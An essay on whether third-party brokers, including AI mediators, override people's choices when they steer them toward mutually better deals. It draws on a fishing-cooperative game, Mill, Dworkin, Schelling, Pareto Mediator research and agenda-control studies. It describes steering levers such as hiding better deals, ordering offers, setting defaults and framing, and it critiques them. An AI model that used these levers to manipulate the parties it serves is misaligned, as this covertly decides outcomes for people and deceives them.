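# Whether an AI that steers people toward a deal better for all of them overrides their choices

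## Deals that everyone prefers and no one reaches alone

A group can end up with an outcome that every member likes less than another one they could have reached together. This can happen even when no one is stupid or malicious, and the members may all see it coming. Outsiders such as mediators and diplomats can often help. In this report, a broker is a third party, human or AI, that proposes or arranges deals between the parties.

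Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do some of this work. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had one mediate a dispute over a basketball jersey between a human seller and a buyer played by an AI. The mediator could see how much each side cared about each point in dispute. Brokers like this seldom force anyone, but they do steer, which means they influence which deal the parties reach through the choice of offers, wording, order, defaults or information, while leaving each party free to say no. People disagree about how much that freedom matters. The broker may have helped the parties get something they wanted and could not get alone, or it may have made the decision for them and left them only to sign it.

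### Two fishing cooperatives

Two cooperatives, North and South, fish the same bay. Each can limit its catch this season or overfish. The payoffs below list North's points first. The points measure how well the season turns out for each cooperative's members, all things considered.

| | South restrains | South overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| North restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| North overfishes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

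If South restrains, North gets 6 by restraining and 8 by overfishing. If South overfishes, North gets 1 by restraining and 3 by overfishing. North doesn't know what South will do, but overfishing earns it two more points either way. South faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both overfish and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by restraining.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, in which each side does best by cheating alone, next best when both show restraint, worse when both cheat, and worst when it alone shows restraint (here 8 > 6 > 3 > 1). The argument holds even if each side knows only its own payoffs. Taking turns at cheating would also leave both sides worse off than joint restraint,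 since 8 one season and 1 the next average 4.5, which is less than 6.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls preferences or aims collectively self-defeating when everyone's acting on them leaves everyone worse served by those same preferences or aims. One of his examples is fishermen in an overfished sea. Another is commuters, who each go faster by car but all go slower when everyone drives than when everyone takes the bus. Parfit adds that the people need not be selfish, since the same thing happens when each acts for his family. A cooperative that acts for its members fits this description well enough. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, points out that the parties can have all the relevant information, follow their own interest correctly, and still lose by it, so a broker who merely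 explained the situation to North and South would change nothing.

The move from 3, 3 to 6, 6 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by a stated measure and from a stated starting point. Whether a move to 6, 6 qualifies depends on the starting point. From 8, 1, it does not, however fair it looks, because North loses two points. When people talk about deals, the usual starting point is the no-deal outcome, which is what each party gets if they make no agreement. Here that is 3, 3.

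Real fisheries are more complicated than the case of North and South, which assumes a single season, separate decisions and no later retaliation. Parfit thinks people can seldom be sure that they face a two-party dilemma, because what one side does this year may change what the other does next year, though he thinks dilemmas with very many people are common. More generally, *The Drama Of The Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) argues that the prediction of overuse depends on assumptions about people's motives and the rules they live under. Those assumptions sometimes hold. According to *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Basurto and Ostrom, 2009), overharvesting is frequent where users are anonymous, don't trust one another, cannot communicate and have no settled rules.

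Where people can talk, they may not need a broker. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case study from SES Library, describes how fishermen at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, stopped crowding the best sites and cutting off one another's fish. Each September they met in a coffee house, listed the named sites and drew lots for them. Every boat then moved one site east each day until January, and one site west each day once the fish turned back. They took about fifteen years to arrive at this system, which suggests that part of a broker's appeal is that it could reach a deal faster.

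### Four deals

Suppose now that North and South can make an agreement that somebody will enforce, and that four agreements are possible.

| Deal | North | South | Gain over no deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | +3, +3 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 4 | +4, +1 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 7 | +1, +4 | 11 |
| D | 9 | 3.5 | +6, +0.5 | 12.5 |

A is the equal split from before. B and C tilt the quota toward one side or the other. D gives most of the quota to North, whose boats fish more cheaply, so its total is the largest of the four and South's share is the smallest. All four are Pareto improvements on the no-deal outcome of 3, 3, so requiring that a deal be better for everyone than no deal rules out none of them. None is a Pareto improvement on any of the others, because every switch between them leaves one side worse off.

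It also covers only the parties that someone has counted. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed to share 79.45 per cent of the north-east Atlantic mackerel catch among themselves, without the EU or Greenland. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports the complaint of the EU fishing industry, which has a stake in the matter. Still, a deal can be good for all four signatories and bad for a fleet that had no part in negotiating it.

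### What keeps the parties from a deal

The most obvious obstacle is the temptation to cheat. Even after North and South agree on A, each can still gain two points by overfishing, so they need enforcement. Parfit's options include making the self-serving act impossible (for example, by destroying the nets, though he sees the drawbacks) and penalizing it. Any fine above two points would be enough here, if someone reliably collects it. A broker can write inspections and fines into the deal, or make the parties' moves itself.

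*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that takes over moves in this way. Each player names a move and chooses whether to delegate, which lets the mediator change it. If two or more players delegate, the mediator looks for moves that leave none of them worse off than the moves they named, and picks the set with the largest total payoff for them. North and South would both name overfishing and delegate, and the mediator would restrain them both, giving each a payoff of 6. If only one player delegates, the mediator changes nothing. In simulations, learning agents delegated to this mediator far more often than to an older design that uses the players who delegate to punish those who don't. The mediator needs real control over the boats, and somebody has to choose its rule for picking among moves.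 Given the four deals above, this rule would select D, because a total of 12.5 is more than 12.

Uncertainty about what others will do can prevent a deal even when nobody wants to cheat. Suppose the members of each cooperative would be ashamed to overfish while the other side restrained, and this shame lowers the lone overfisher's payoff from 8 to 5, leaving the other payoffs unchanged. Now North does best to restrain if South restrains (6 against 5), and to overfish if South overfishes (3 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. If *p* is the chance that South restrains, North's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from overfishing, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two well-meaning cooperatives that each see a fifty percent chance of the other restraining will both overfish. They need a shared expectation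 of restraint, which, as Parfit notes, a reluctance to exploit others cannot create by itself. A broker can collect both promises and announce them together, or publish each day's landings.

People can also fail to find a good trade, and solving that problem takes search. D exists only because North's costs are lower. South may not know that, and North may not want to disclose its costs. A broker who sees both sets of figures can see that moving quota north adds to the total. The jersey dispute was similar. The buyer put 57 of 100 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping a bad review of the seller up, while the human sellers put on average about 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. A refund in exchange for removing the review is a good trade for both, but angry people miss it. Hale and Gratch found that the AI suggested trade-offs significantly more often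 than novice human mediators did, though its advantage in joint gains was only marginally significant.

Search can also turn up too many good deals. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes two friends who would much rather drink together than apart but prefer different pubs. If they meet, the one who prefers that pub gets 20 and the other gets 10. If each goes to their favourite alone, they get 2 each. Both gain from meeting at either pub, but they may still fail to meet. States that fish the north-east Atlantic have a similar problem with much more at stake. They agree on a total catch but not on the shares, and then set their own quotas, which add up to more than scientists advise. The Russian trade outlet Fishnews, in *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*, cites an estimate by the Marine Stewardship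 Council, which certifies fisheries, that catches of mackerel, blue whiting and herring exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade. A broker could end such a stalemate by proposing one split and getting everyone to focus on it, but it would then have a large say in who gets the fish.

### The broker's levers

Anyone who brokers a deal has to decide what to propose, which offer to make first, and how to word it. Each such decision is also a way to influence the outcome, and six matter for North and South.

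| Lever | Small example |
|---|---|
| Menu (the set of deals the broker puts before the parties) | The broker presents B and D and leaves out A and C. |
| Order | It opens with C, and the delegates judge every later offer against C. |
| Default | The draft contract contains B's quotas and takes effect on Friday unless someone objects. |
| Framing as gain or loss | It describes B to South as one point more than no deal, or as two points less than an equal split. |
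| Selective information | It tells South that D brings South 3.5 and omits that D brings North 9. |
| Private talks with each side | It asks each side alone for the least it would accept, then builds an offer just above that. |

Horner, Morelli and Squintani model a conflict in which one side may be weak and the other does not know it. A mediator with no power to enforce anything can do as well as an arbitrator, because it hears each side in confidence and makes recommendations that do not reveal that a side is weak. Direct talks between the parties cannot match this because they offer no confidentiality. In this model, withholding information helps bring about peace, and a rule that brokers must tell everyone everything would lose that benefit.

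A broker can also influence people in ways no one intended. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI held private talks with the parties before they negotiated. Affirming content appeared in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent of human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, people rated the issues as slightly more important to them on average (+0.20), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). The researchers interpreted this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the AI's prompts to make it push back more. The evidence is correlational and the shifts are small, but the AI's affirmation may have hardened people's positions.

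### Open and covert override

To override a party is to replace its own decision with someone else's, openly by force or covertly by arranging the choice. The open kind is easy to recognise, as when a harbour authority seizes South's nets and announces that deal D is now in force. But forcing people does not always override them, because they can choose to be forced. Parfit discusses compulsory sterilisation after a second child in an overcrowded country, and suggests that a unanimous referendum in favour might remove what is horrendous about it.

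The covert kind is harder, and some would deny that it exists. Suppose the broker has found all four deals and shows South only D. South's delegates compare 3.5 with 3 and sign. No one lied to them or threatened them, and they could have walked away, but they would have held out for A if they had known about it. Did the delegates decide, or did the broker? One answer draws on an argument of John Stuart Mill and Gerald Dworkin that people sometimes need an arrangement binding all of them to get what each of them wants. The opposing answer starts from the fact that choosing among the four deals also determines who gets what.

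There are three possible tests of whether steering is acceptable. Under the consent test, it is acceptable if the parties validly agreed to the deal or to the broker's way of working. Under the outcome test, it is acceptable if every party ends up better off by its own standard. Under the publicity test, it is acceptable only if the broker could disclose it to the people it steers and still defend it to them. South signed D and gained half a point over no deal, but it is hard to see what the broker would tell South about A.

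## The case that steering carries out what people want

The broker who showed South only deal D has a defence whose core comes from John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848, Book V, chapter XI). Mill thought governments should usually leave people alone, because people tend to know their own interests best. But he made an exception for people who judge their interests correctly and still can't act on that judgment unless others do the same. Such people may need a law, he wrote, "to give effect to that judgment". On this view, the law supplies the cooperation they lack without overriding their opinion of what is good for them.

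### Nine hours instead of ten

Mill imagines factory workers who believe, correctly, that cutting their day from ten hours to nine would leave daily wages the same, or nearly so. He says they still would not simply go home an hour earlier, because a man who insists on nine hours while everyone else works ten will lose either his job or a tenth of his pay. If the workers agree to stop at nine, anyone who breaks the agreement gets the old day's wages for nine hours' work, plus another hour's wages. The more people keep to nine hours, the more each of them can gain by working ten. North and South are in the same position on a smaller scale.

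Mill would have preferred to leave working hours to custom, with most people working nine hours and those who wanted more money working ten. He granted that this would do no harm if a large majority kept to nine, but he expected so many to take the extra hour that the rest would have to follow, until everyone was back to ten hours for the old wage. The workers might therefore consent to a law that penalises longer hours. Mill did not recommend such a law, and said that nobody in the country had demanded one.

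He applied the same reasoning to settlers in a new colony, who might all do better if each claimed less land, though a settler who holds back alone gains nothing. Even laws against theft fit the pattern, since everyone gains if nobody steals, but a person gains nothing by refraining while everyone else is free to rob him.

### Benefits that people already recognise

A legal limit on working hours can give workers something they want but haven't agreed on among themselves. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. He considers the objection that a forty-hour week is the state deciding what is good for workers, since they could have agreed on shorter hours if they wanted them. He replies, following Mill, that when each worker gains by breaking a rule the others keep, the lack of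 an agreement is poor evidence that they don't want one. Compulsion may be the only feasible way to get a benefit that everyone concerned already recognises. Dworkin contrasts this with coercing people for a good they don't recognise, which is closer to what Mill objected to.

The economist Thomas Schelling begins *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players went without helmets, even after a stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that Boston's television viewers knew he hadn't.

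This evidence is thin because it rests on *Newsweek*'s quotations from a few players. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots. That would be much better evidence, but the *Newsweek* quotations don't establish it. *Newsweek* also reported that many players believed a helmet would make them play worse, so those players faced more than a coordination problem.

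Schelling also points out that a rule can change how people feel about the act it requires. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but a baseball batter doesn't, because his league requires one. Schelling also mentions boys who would never rent a tuxedo for a school dance on their own but like being forced to wear one. Perhaps South's delegates would likewise accept a quota proposed by an outsider like the broker, even if they would be embarrassed to offer it to North themselves.

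### Changing the situation or changing the people

Parfit divides solutions to such dilemmas into political ones, which change people's situation, as fines do, and psychological ones, which change the people themselves. People might become trustworthy, more altruistic, or unwilling to benefit from others' restraint without doing their share, or they might do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. Parfit thinks these moral solutions are often better, partly because nobody has to enforce them, but that situations are easier to change than people.

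A broker who changes only the situation leaves North and South wanting what they wanted before. Inspections and fines make it safe for both to limit their catch, so each cooperative does better by its own existing aims. It seems fair to call that carrying out their wishes. That is harder to say of a broker who tries to influence the delegates themselves. Describing deal B as a gain or as a loss doesn't change anyone's catch, so Mill's argument gives the broker no reason to do it unless the wording corrects a mistake.

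A broker can also do work that each party would rather leave to someone else. Parfit points out that getting a political solution adopted usually takes effort from many people and also benefits people who did nothing to help, which creates a second dilemma.

A broker who only removes the obstacle seems milder than Mill's law, because each party to a brokered deal may refuse it, while a law binds even the workers who opposed it. A defender of brokers could cite Dworkin, who wants to keep paternalistic laws to a minimum and holds that if society can reach its end without restricting liberty, it must do so even at great expense.

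The comparison gets harder when there are many parties. Suppose that twenty boat owners fish a bay, and that each owner who limits their catch gives up 3 points and adds half a point to every owner's season, including their own. If all twenty limit their catch, each gains 7 points. Schelling asks how small a group could profit from restraint while everyone else ignores it. Here the smallest such group is seven owners, who would gain half a point each, while the other thirteen would gain 3.5 each without limiting their catch. If the broker's contract takes effect once seven owners have signed, it may never get an eighth, because the eighth owner would give up 3 points to get back half a point.

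The broker could instead write a contract that takes effect only if all twenty sign, which Parfit calls a conditional agreement. Every owner then has a good reason to join, since the alternative is no deal. But a single owner who refuses, from spite or because he likes the free-for-all, stops the deal for the other nineteen, and Parfit thinks unanimity is hard to get in large groups. A law avoids both difficulties by overruling those who refuse. With only two cooperatives the problem is much smaller, since a deal needs both of them anyway.

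### A mediator that players can decline

McAleer and colleagues built the right to refuse into an algorithm, the Pareto Mediator, which changes moves only for players who delegate to it. It must leave each of them at least as well off as under the moves the players named. If *s* is the set of named moves and *s*′ is the mediator's replacement, then *u*ᵢ(*s*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*) must hold for each delegating player *i*, where *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff.

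North and South each have four options, since each can name either move and can delegate or not. The mediator changes the outcome in only one of the sixteen combinations, when both name overfishing and both delegate. Each side then gets 6 and cannot do better by switching alone. If North stops delegating, it gets 3, and if it names restraint, it gets 1.

Under this constraint, a cooperative that names the generous move can end up much worse off than with no deal. Suppose that North names restraint, South names overfishing, and both delegate. The starting point is now 1 for North and 8 for South. Every alternative would give South less than 8, so the mediator leaves North with 1, which is much worse for North than no deal.

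With two players, a player never loses by delegating. If the other player keeps control, nothing changes, and if the other player delegates too, the constraint applies. McAleer and colleagues note that this doesn't always hold with three or more players, where a player may do better by staying out. The constraint also protects only the players who delegate, so the mediator may make an outsider worse off. The designers chose to maximise the total, and they say that another measure of group welfare would work as well.

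Their restaurant simulation bears most directly on the right to refuse. The researchers used Yelp reviews to model diners booking tables at 300 restaurants, each with one to ten places. If too many diners booked the same restaurant, only some got a table. The mediator had to estimate the diners' tastes from the reviews. When the estimates were accurate, it did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. Then the researchers gave the diners private tastes strong enough to outweigh the estimates, and the planner often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. McAleer and colleagues report that the mediator now did much better than the planner, and still better than no mediator, because diners could keep their own bookings.

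So refusal can correct a broker's mistakes about what people want, and this seems to me the best evidence on the defenders' side.

 

The simulated diners are a limited comparison, though, because they booked repeatedly and learned from experience whether delegating helped them. South's delegates sign once, and the season is over by the time they find out whether the broker understood them.

The other simulations had similar results. In one, agents had to find partners, and the mediator paired up the delegating agents who were still unmatched. The mediator's advantage grew with the number of agents, because finding a match alone became harder. In another, called Cleanup, two agents picked apples that grew only if someone kept a river clean. Each could hand control to the mediator at the start of a round, and the mediator then played strategies trained to maximise their combined reward. Both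 agents learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose.

The older, punishing design did badly in Cleanup, where agents never learned to delegate to it. In the restaurant game, if one diner books for himself, that design sends everyone else to the same restaurant. The defence of steering therefore requires both that a party can say no and that saying no leaves it roughly where it would have been without the broker.

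The Pareto Mediator was an early proposal, and all the players in these experiments were simulated.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, want mediators to step in earlier, when people choose the model, instructions and tools for the AI agents that will bargain for them. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this choice is itself a game, and it can go wrong in the same way as fishing.

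In the first example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other side does, each party does best with the cheap model, and the second does best to add the tool. Both end up with 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, though the first party would gain only slightly, getting 3.91 while the second got 4.23.

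A mediator could pay the parties to choose differently, recommend choices, control what they know, or remove options. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example of removing an option, the platform bans the price tool. Both parties still choose the cheap model, and they now get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses 0.05. Mill's argument can't justify even this small loss, because the second party never judged the ban to be in its interest. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can leave someone worse off, and suggest that designers may require a Pareto improvement where the context calls for it. The defence of steering depends on this requirement, which their scheme leaves optional.

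They also used records of bargaining between thirteen language models. Restricting both sides to one company's models raised their combined payoff by about 11 per cent, but only if the platform also excluded one outdated model. With that model available, the parties could settle on a pair of models that left them worse off than no intervention. Recommending pairs of models, and giving the parties vouchers when both followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent, at an expected cost of about a tenth of the original payoff. The voucher scheme is closer to what Mill's argument supports, because every model stays available. But both percentages are increases in the combined payoff, which can rise while one side loses, as in the price-tool example.

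Madmon and Tennenholtz answer the objection that markets correct themselves by conceding that some interactions need no mediator and that intervening can do harm. They want researchers to develop ways to tell when intervention is needed.

### People who don't want the benefit

Dworkin's distinction depends on the words "all concerned". The hockey players who thought that helmets would hurt their game did not recognise the benefit, or at least did not think it was worth the harm. Dworkin acknowledges this difficulty and says that most motorcyclists value their safety, but some value riding without a helmet more. Similarly, South's members might care about the fish but doubt that the bay is overfished. The 6 in the table would then be only the broker's estimate of their season, which they would reject.

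Defenders can reply that such people may turn the deal down, and that a sensible broker would ask them before proposing anything. This reply works as long as the broker accepts their answer. A broker who goes ahead on the grounds that South would agree if it understood the figures is relying on hypothetical consent, which is a different argument from Mill's.

Other people understand the benefit and still prefer things as they are. Some of Mill's workers would rather have the tenth hour's pay. Dworkin notes a similar problem with forcing smokers to quit, since only some of them want to. Using a broker doesn't fully solve this problem, because the right to refuse belongs to South's delegates rather than to each skipper. The skipper with the fastest boat in South may do best in a free-for-all, but his own cooperative can agree to end it against his wishes.

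The defenders' best answer is to exempt him or pay him. An exemption is safe if the others will keep to the deal without him, which Mill doubted in the case of factory hours. Payment is more promising, because a deal worth 3 points to South should leave something to compensate him with. If South doesn't pay, defenders can say that the fault lies in how South governs itself, and that any union that signs a contract for its members faces the same complaint. That defense seems right when the broker has dealt openly with South's delegates, but it is weaker if the broker chose to deal with them because they were easier to persuade than the skippers.

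Schelling also warns that the people who need help to act together may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence, or firms organising a monopoly. A broker who helps them carries out what they want, but everyone else has reason to oppose that help.

### From some better deal to this one

Mill's workers choose between nine hours and ten, and hockey players choose whether to wear a helmet. In cases like these there is only one alternative to the status quo, so anyone who wants a better arrangement wants that one. Much of a broker's work is drafting, which can produce this kind of choice. Schelling, who limits his article to choices between two options, observes that a treaty offers many possibilities until somebody drafts it, after which there is usually a single choice to make.

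In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, the mediator's promise determines which party gets the outcome it prefers. Two parties must each choose a message format for their agents. Both want to use the same format, but the first prefers ordinary language and the second prefers a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever party chooses ordinary language while the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each party whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays the bonus. A similar promise about the structured format would have led both to choose that format instead, again without the mediator paying anything.

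Defenders reply that the mediator can pick the format at random, with equal chances, and recommend it to both. Each party then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it. This keeps the mediator from favouring anyone, although somebody still has to decide which options go into the draw. If the broker drew between B and C for North and South, each would get 5.5 on average, less than the 6 each would get from A.

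They can also say that South preferred 3.5 to 3, was free to refuse, and would probably have had no deal without the broker. All of this is true, and it justifies offering D to a party whose only alternative is overfishing. But South would also have had a judgment about how D compared with A, and the broker gave it no chance to act on that judgment.

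## The case that control of the menu is control of the outcome

South's delegates signed deal D because 3.5 is more than 3. They and North's delegates would have signed A, B or C for the same reason if the broker had shown them only that deal. The wish to escape joint overfishing explains why there is a deal, but not why South gets 3.5 when it could have had 6 or 7. People who object to steering say the broker decided how much South gets.

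### Which deal a rule picks

There are several neutral rules for choosing a deal, and they don't all pick the same one. This weakens the defence that the broker chose nothing because it followed a neutral rule. The Pareto Mediator's rule picks the deal with the largest total, which is D. Another rule picks the deal with the largest Nash product, which is the two sides' gains over no deal multiplied together.

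| Deal | North's gain | South's gain | Product of gains | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 12.5 |

A has the highest Nash product, and D has the lowest because North's gain is multiplied by only a half. A broker who wanted the most for North, provided South gained at least one point, would pick B, and the same rule with the sides swapped would lead to C. Each deal on the list is therefore the best one under some rule. The last two rules openly favor one side, but a broker whose fee comes from that side might well follow one of them.

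Choosing the largest total also assumes that a point matters as much to South as to North. If a point to South counts for more than 1.2 points to North, A has the larger total, and if it counts for more than 2, C does. The Nash product avoids this problem, since doubling all of South's points doubles all four products and doesn't change their order. North would still hardly see the rule as neutral, because North gets 9 under one rule and 6 under the other.

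If the cooperatives know these figures, they will argue about the rule just as they would have argued about the deals. They may well agree on a rule if they don't know the figures yet, but then the defence of the broker is that they consented to its method, rather than that it gave them the result they wanted.

### One offer and a bad alternative

Economists have studied this kind of power outside AI for decades. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and is the only person who can propose a budget to local voters. Unless a majority accepts the proposal, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance.

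Suppose the voter in the middle wants the town to spend 10 million on schools, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If rival politicians could make competing proposals, their proposals would move toward 10 million. With only one official making proposals, the result depends on the fall-back. If the fall-back is 8 million, this voter will accept anything up to 12 million. If it is 4 million, the voter will accept up to 16 million, and if rejection means no money for schools, up to 20 million. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when one fall-back is better for the voters than another, the official can never get a larger budget approved under the better fall-back than under the worse one.

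Oddly, most voters may therefore be better off if the official can levy a moderate tax without their approval than if every tax needs it, since refusing a tax would then close the schools. Romer and Rosenthal suggested looking for this effect in Oregon, where the law tied the budget a school district could raise without a vote to its 1916 spending. They predicted that districts that had spent little in 1916 would be approving larger budgets than similar districts that had spent more, but they had not yet tested this when they published it.

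Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The work destroys the old bridge, and three voters decide by majority how much to spend on the new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets so much that all three voters would have preferred to spend less. They can't get a cheaper bridge because nobody has put one to a vote.

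The same could happen to North and South. Imagine a fifth deal that pays the broker's own firm for an expensive inspection scheme and leaves North with 5 and South with 3.5. Both sides would sign it if the alternative were 3 each, although A is better for both. A party's signature shows that a deal beats the fall-back, but the deal can still be worse for every party than another that was available.

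The fall-back matters as much for fishing as for schools. If each cooperative could count on 4 points without a deal, South would refuse D, and A would be the only one of the four deals that gave both sides more than that. If each could expect only 1, South would accept a deal that gave it 1.5. Romer and Rosenthal's official can't change the fall-back. A broker usually can't either, but it can influence what the delegates believe the fall-back is. If South believed a gloomy forecast of next year's fish stocks, D would look generous.

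Everyone in the model is fully informed. The voters can see that the official is taking advantage of them, and they vote yes anyway because no is worse. In South's case, people tend to confuse the broker's power to hide A with its power to be the only one who makes offers. If the broker told South all about A and then still offered D or nothing, a South that cared only about its points would still sign D. A duty to list every deal it had found would stop the broker from hiding A, but it would still be the only one making offers.

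How much of the second power a broker has depends on the parties' other options. North and South could in principle dismiss the broker and write up A themselves, which voters in a school district can't do. Doing without the broker is much harder if it also runs the inspections, or if the season opens on Monday.

### Order and elimination in committees

Having several options, rather than a single offer, may not protect a committee from whoever sets its agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a large flying club they belonged to, which had to decide which aircraft to keep for its members. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences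 of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but added that nobody yet knew how wide the range was.

A made-up club shows how this can work. It has three groups of equal size and three possible fleets.

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
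| Group 2 | Mixed fleet | Large planes | Small planes |
| Group 3 | Large planes | Small planes | Mixed fleet |

In head-to-head votes, small planes beat the mixed fleet, the mixed fleet beats large planes, and large planes beat small ones, each time by two groups to one. If the chair first puts small planes against the mixed fleet and then the winner against large planes, large planes win. Whichever fleet the chair holds back until the end wins, so the chair can get any of the three without lying.

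Members can defend themselves by looking ahead. Group 1 can see that a win for small planes in the first round leads to large planes, which it likes least. If it votes for the mixed fleet at the start, the mixed fleet wins both rounds. This defence has limits in this club, because a chair who expects it can still get large planes by holding back small planes instead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article on voting theory, reports that earlier theorists found that agenda-setters have almost dictatorial power over members who vote for what they like, but considerably less over members who vote strategically. Those theorists considered only one type of agenda. The article finds that agendas have more influence than this, even over strategic voters, when all the types permitted by common parliamentary practice are allowed.

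*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) accepts that Levine and Plott's laboratory experiments leave little doubt that the order of elimination can be a major influence on what a committee chooses. But it describes this as clearly true only where the rules severely restrict casual conversation among members, and as not yet settled elsewhere. A broker may therefore have less influence over North and South if their delegates can talk to each other informally. But a broker who speaks to each side alone and carries offers between them puts them in something close to the condition in which agenda influence was strongest.

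People may also tolerate an agenda they can see is slanted. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some committees a chair chose the order. The chairs chose an order that suited themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs repaid support more often than ordinary members did. People might also forgive a broker who does each side small favours, though that is a guess from one experiment.

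None of these committees gave each member a veto. Two of the three groups in the flying club can leave the third with planes it would never have bought, and a majority of voters can approve a school budget that makes the rest worse off than no new budget would. But nobody can outvote South, so the committee studies are better evidence that order matters than that a broker could do whatever it liked with two cooperatives. Romer and Rosenthal's argument carries over better, because a single offer with a bad alternative works just as well on one voter who can say no.

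### Power that a broker may never use

So far the objection has been that South got a bad deal. Some philosophers would object even if the broker had offered A. Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices the other can make. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) illustrates this with a slave whose kind master never interferes in his life. Pettit considers this slave unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, though the slave would be free if freedom meant only that nobody obstructs you. Hamilton quotes a passage in which Pettit says that open doors are not enough if there is a doorkeeper "who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" with little effort or penalty.

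A broker that knows about A but shows South only D has hidden an option. If the broker knows about all four deals and picks A, it has given South a good option, but South still depends on its goodwill. Such dependence can change how people behave before anyone interferes. Hamilton's example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't reveal his plan to his partner. Delegates who know that the broker chooses which deals they see have a similar reason to be careful about what they tell it, and perhaps to go along with its smaller requests.

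Hamilton is writing about advertising and social media algorithms, whose users never sign a contract with one another, so it isn't obvious whether the charge fits a broker. Whether the broker acts with impunity depends on whether South can later find out what the broker left out and do something about it. The condition about choices is harder to judge. As a defender may point out, South could not have chosen A alone, because A also needs North's agreement. But South could have proposed A if the broker had not taken away the chance, and North, which would also have gained 3 points, had reason to accept. The charge is weaker for any deal that the other side would have refused.

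Pettit also counts interference as unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options. Someone who locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard may be doing him a favour. A broker that never found A has not wronged South in this sense. It is unclear whether a broker that found A but dropped it because a rule ranked D higher has wronged South. South could not tell these brokers apart, because each sends it the same one-page offer.

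Hamilton discusses an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms could make people less subject to domination, because they have no will of their own, take discretion away from officials, and aren't swayed by hunger or pride. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that the people affected must have enough influence over the system to keep it from simply passing on its makers' will. In the bay case, this seems to rightly put the blame on whoever chose the AI broker's rule. The broker has no favourites, but a person decided that it would always take the largest total instead of the largest product, and that decision was worth 2.5 points to South.

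### Menus that adjust to each party

The legal scholar Karen Yeung was worried about systems that keep changing what a person sees. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or changing their economic incentives much. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit in front of the cake. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) uses that term for nudges that software personalises and continually updates using data about the person and everyone else.

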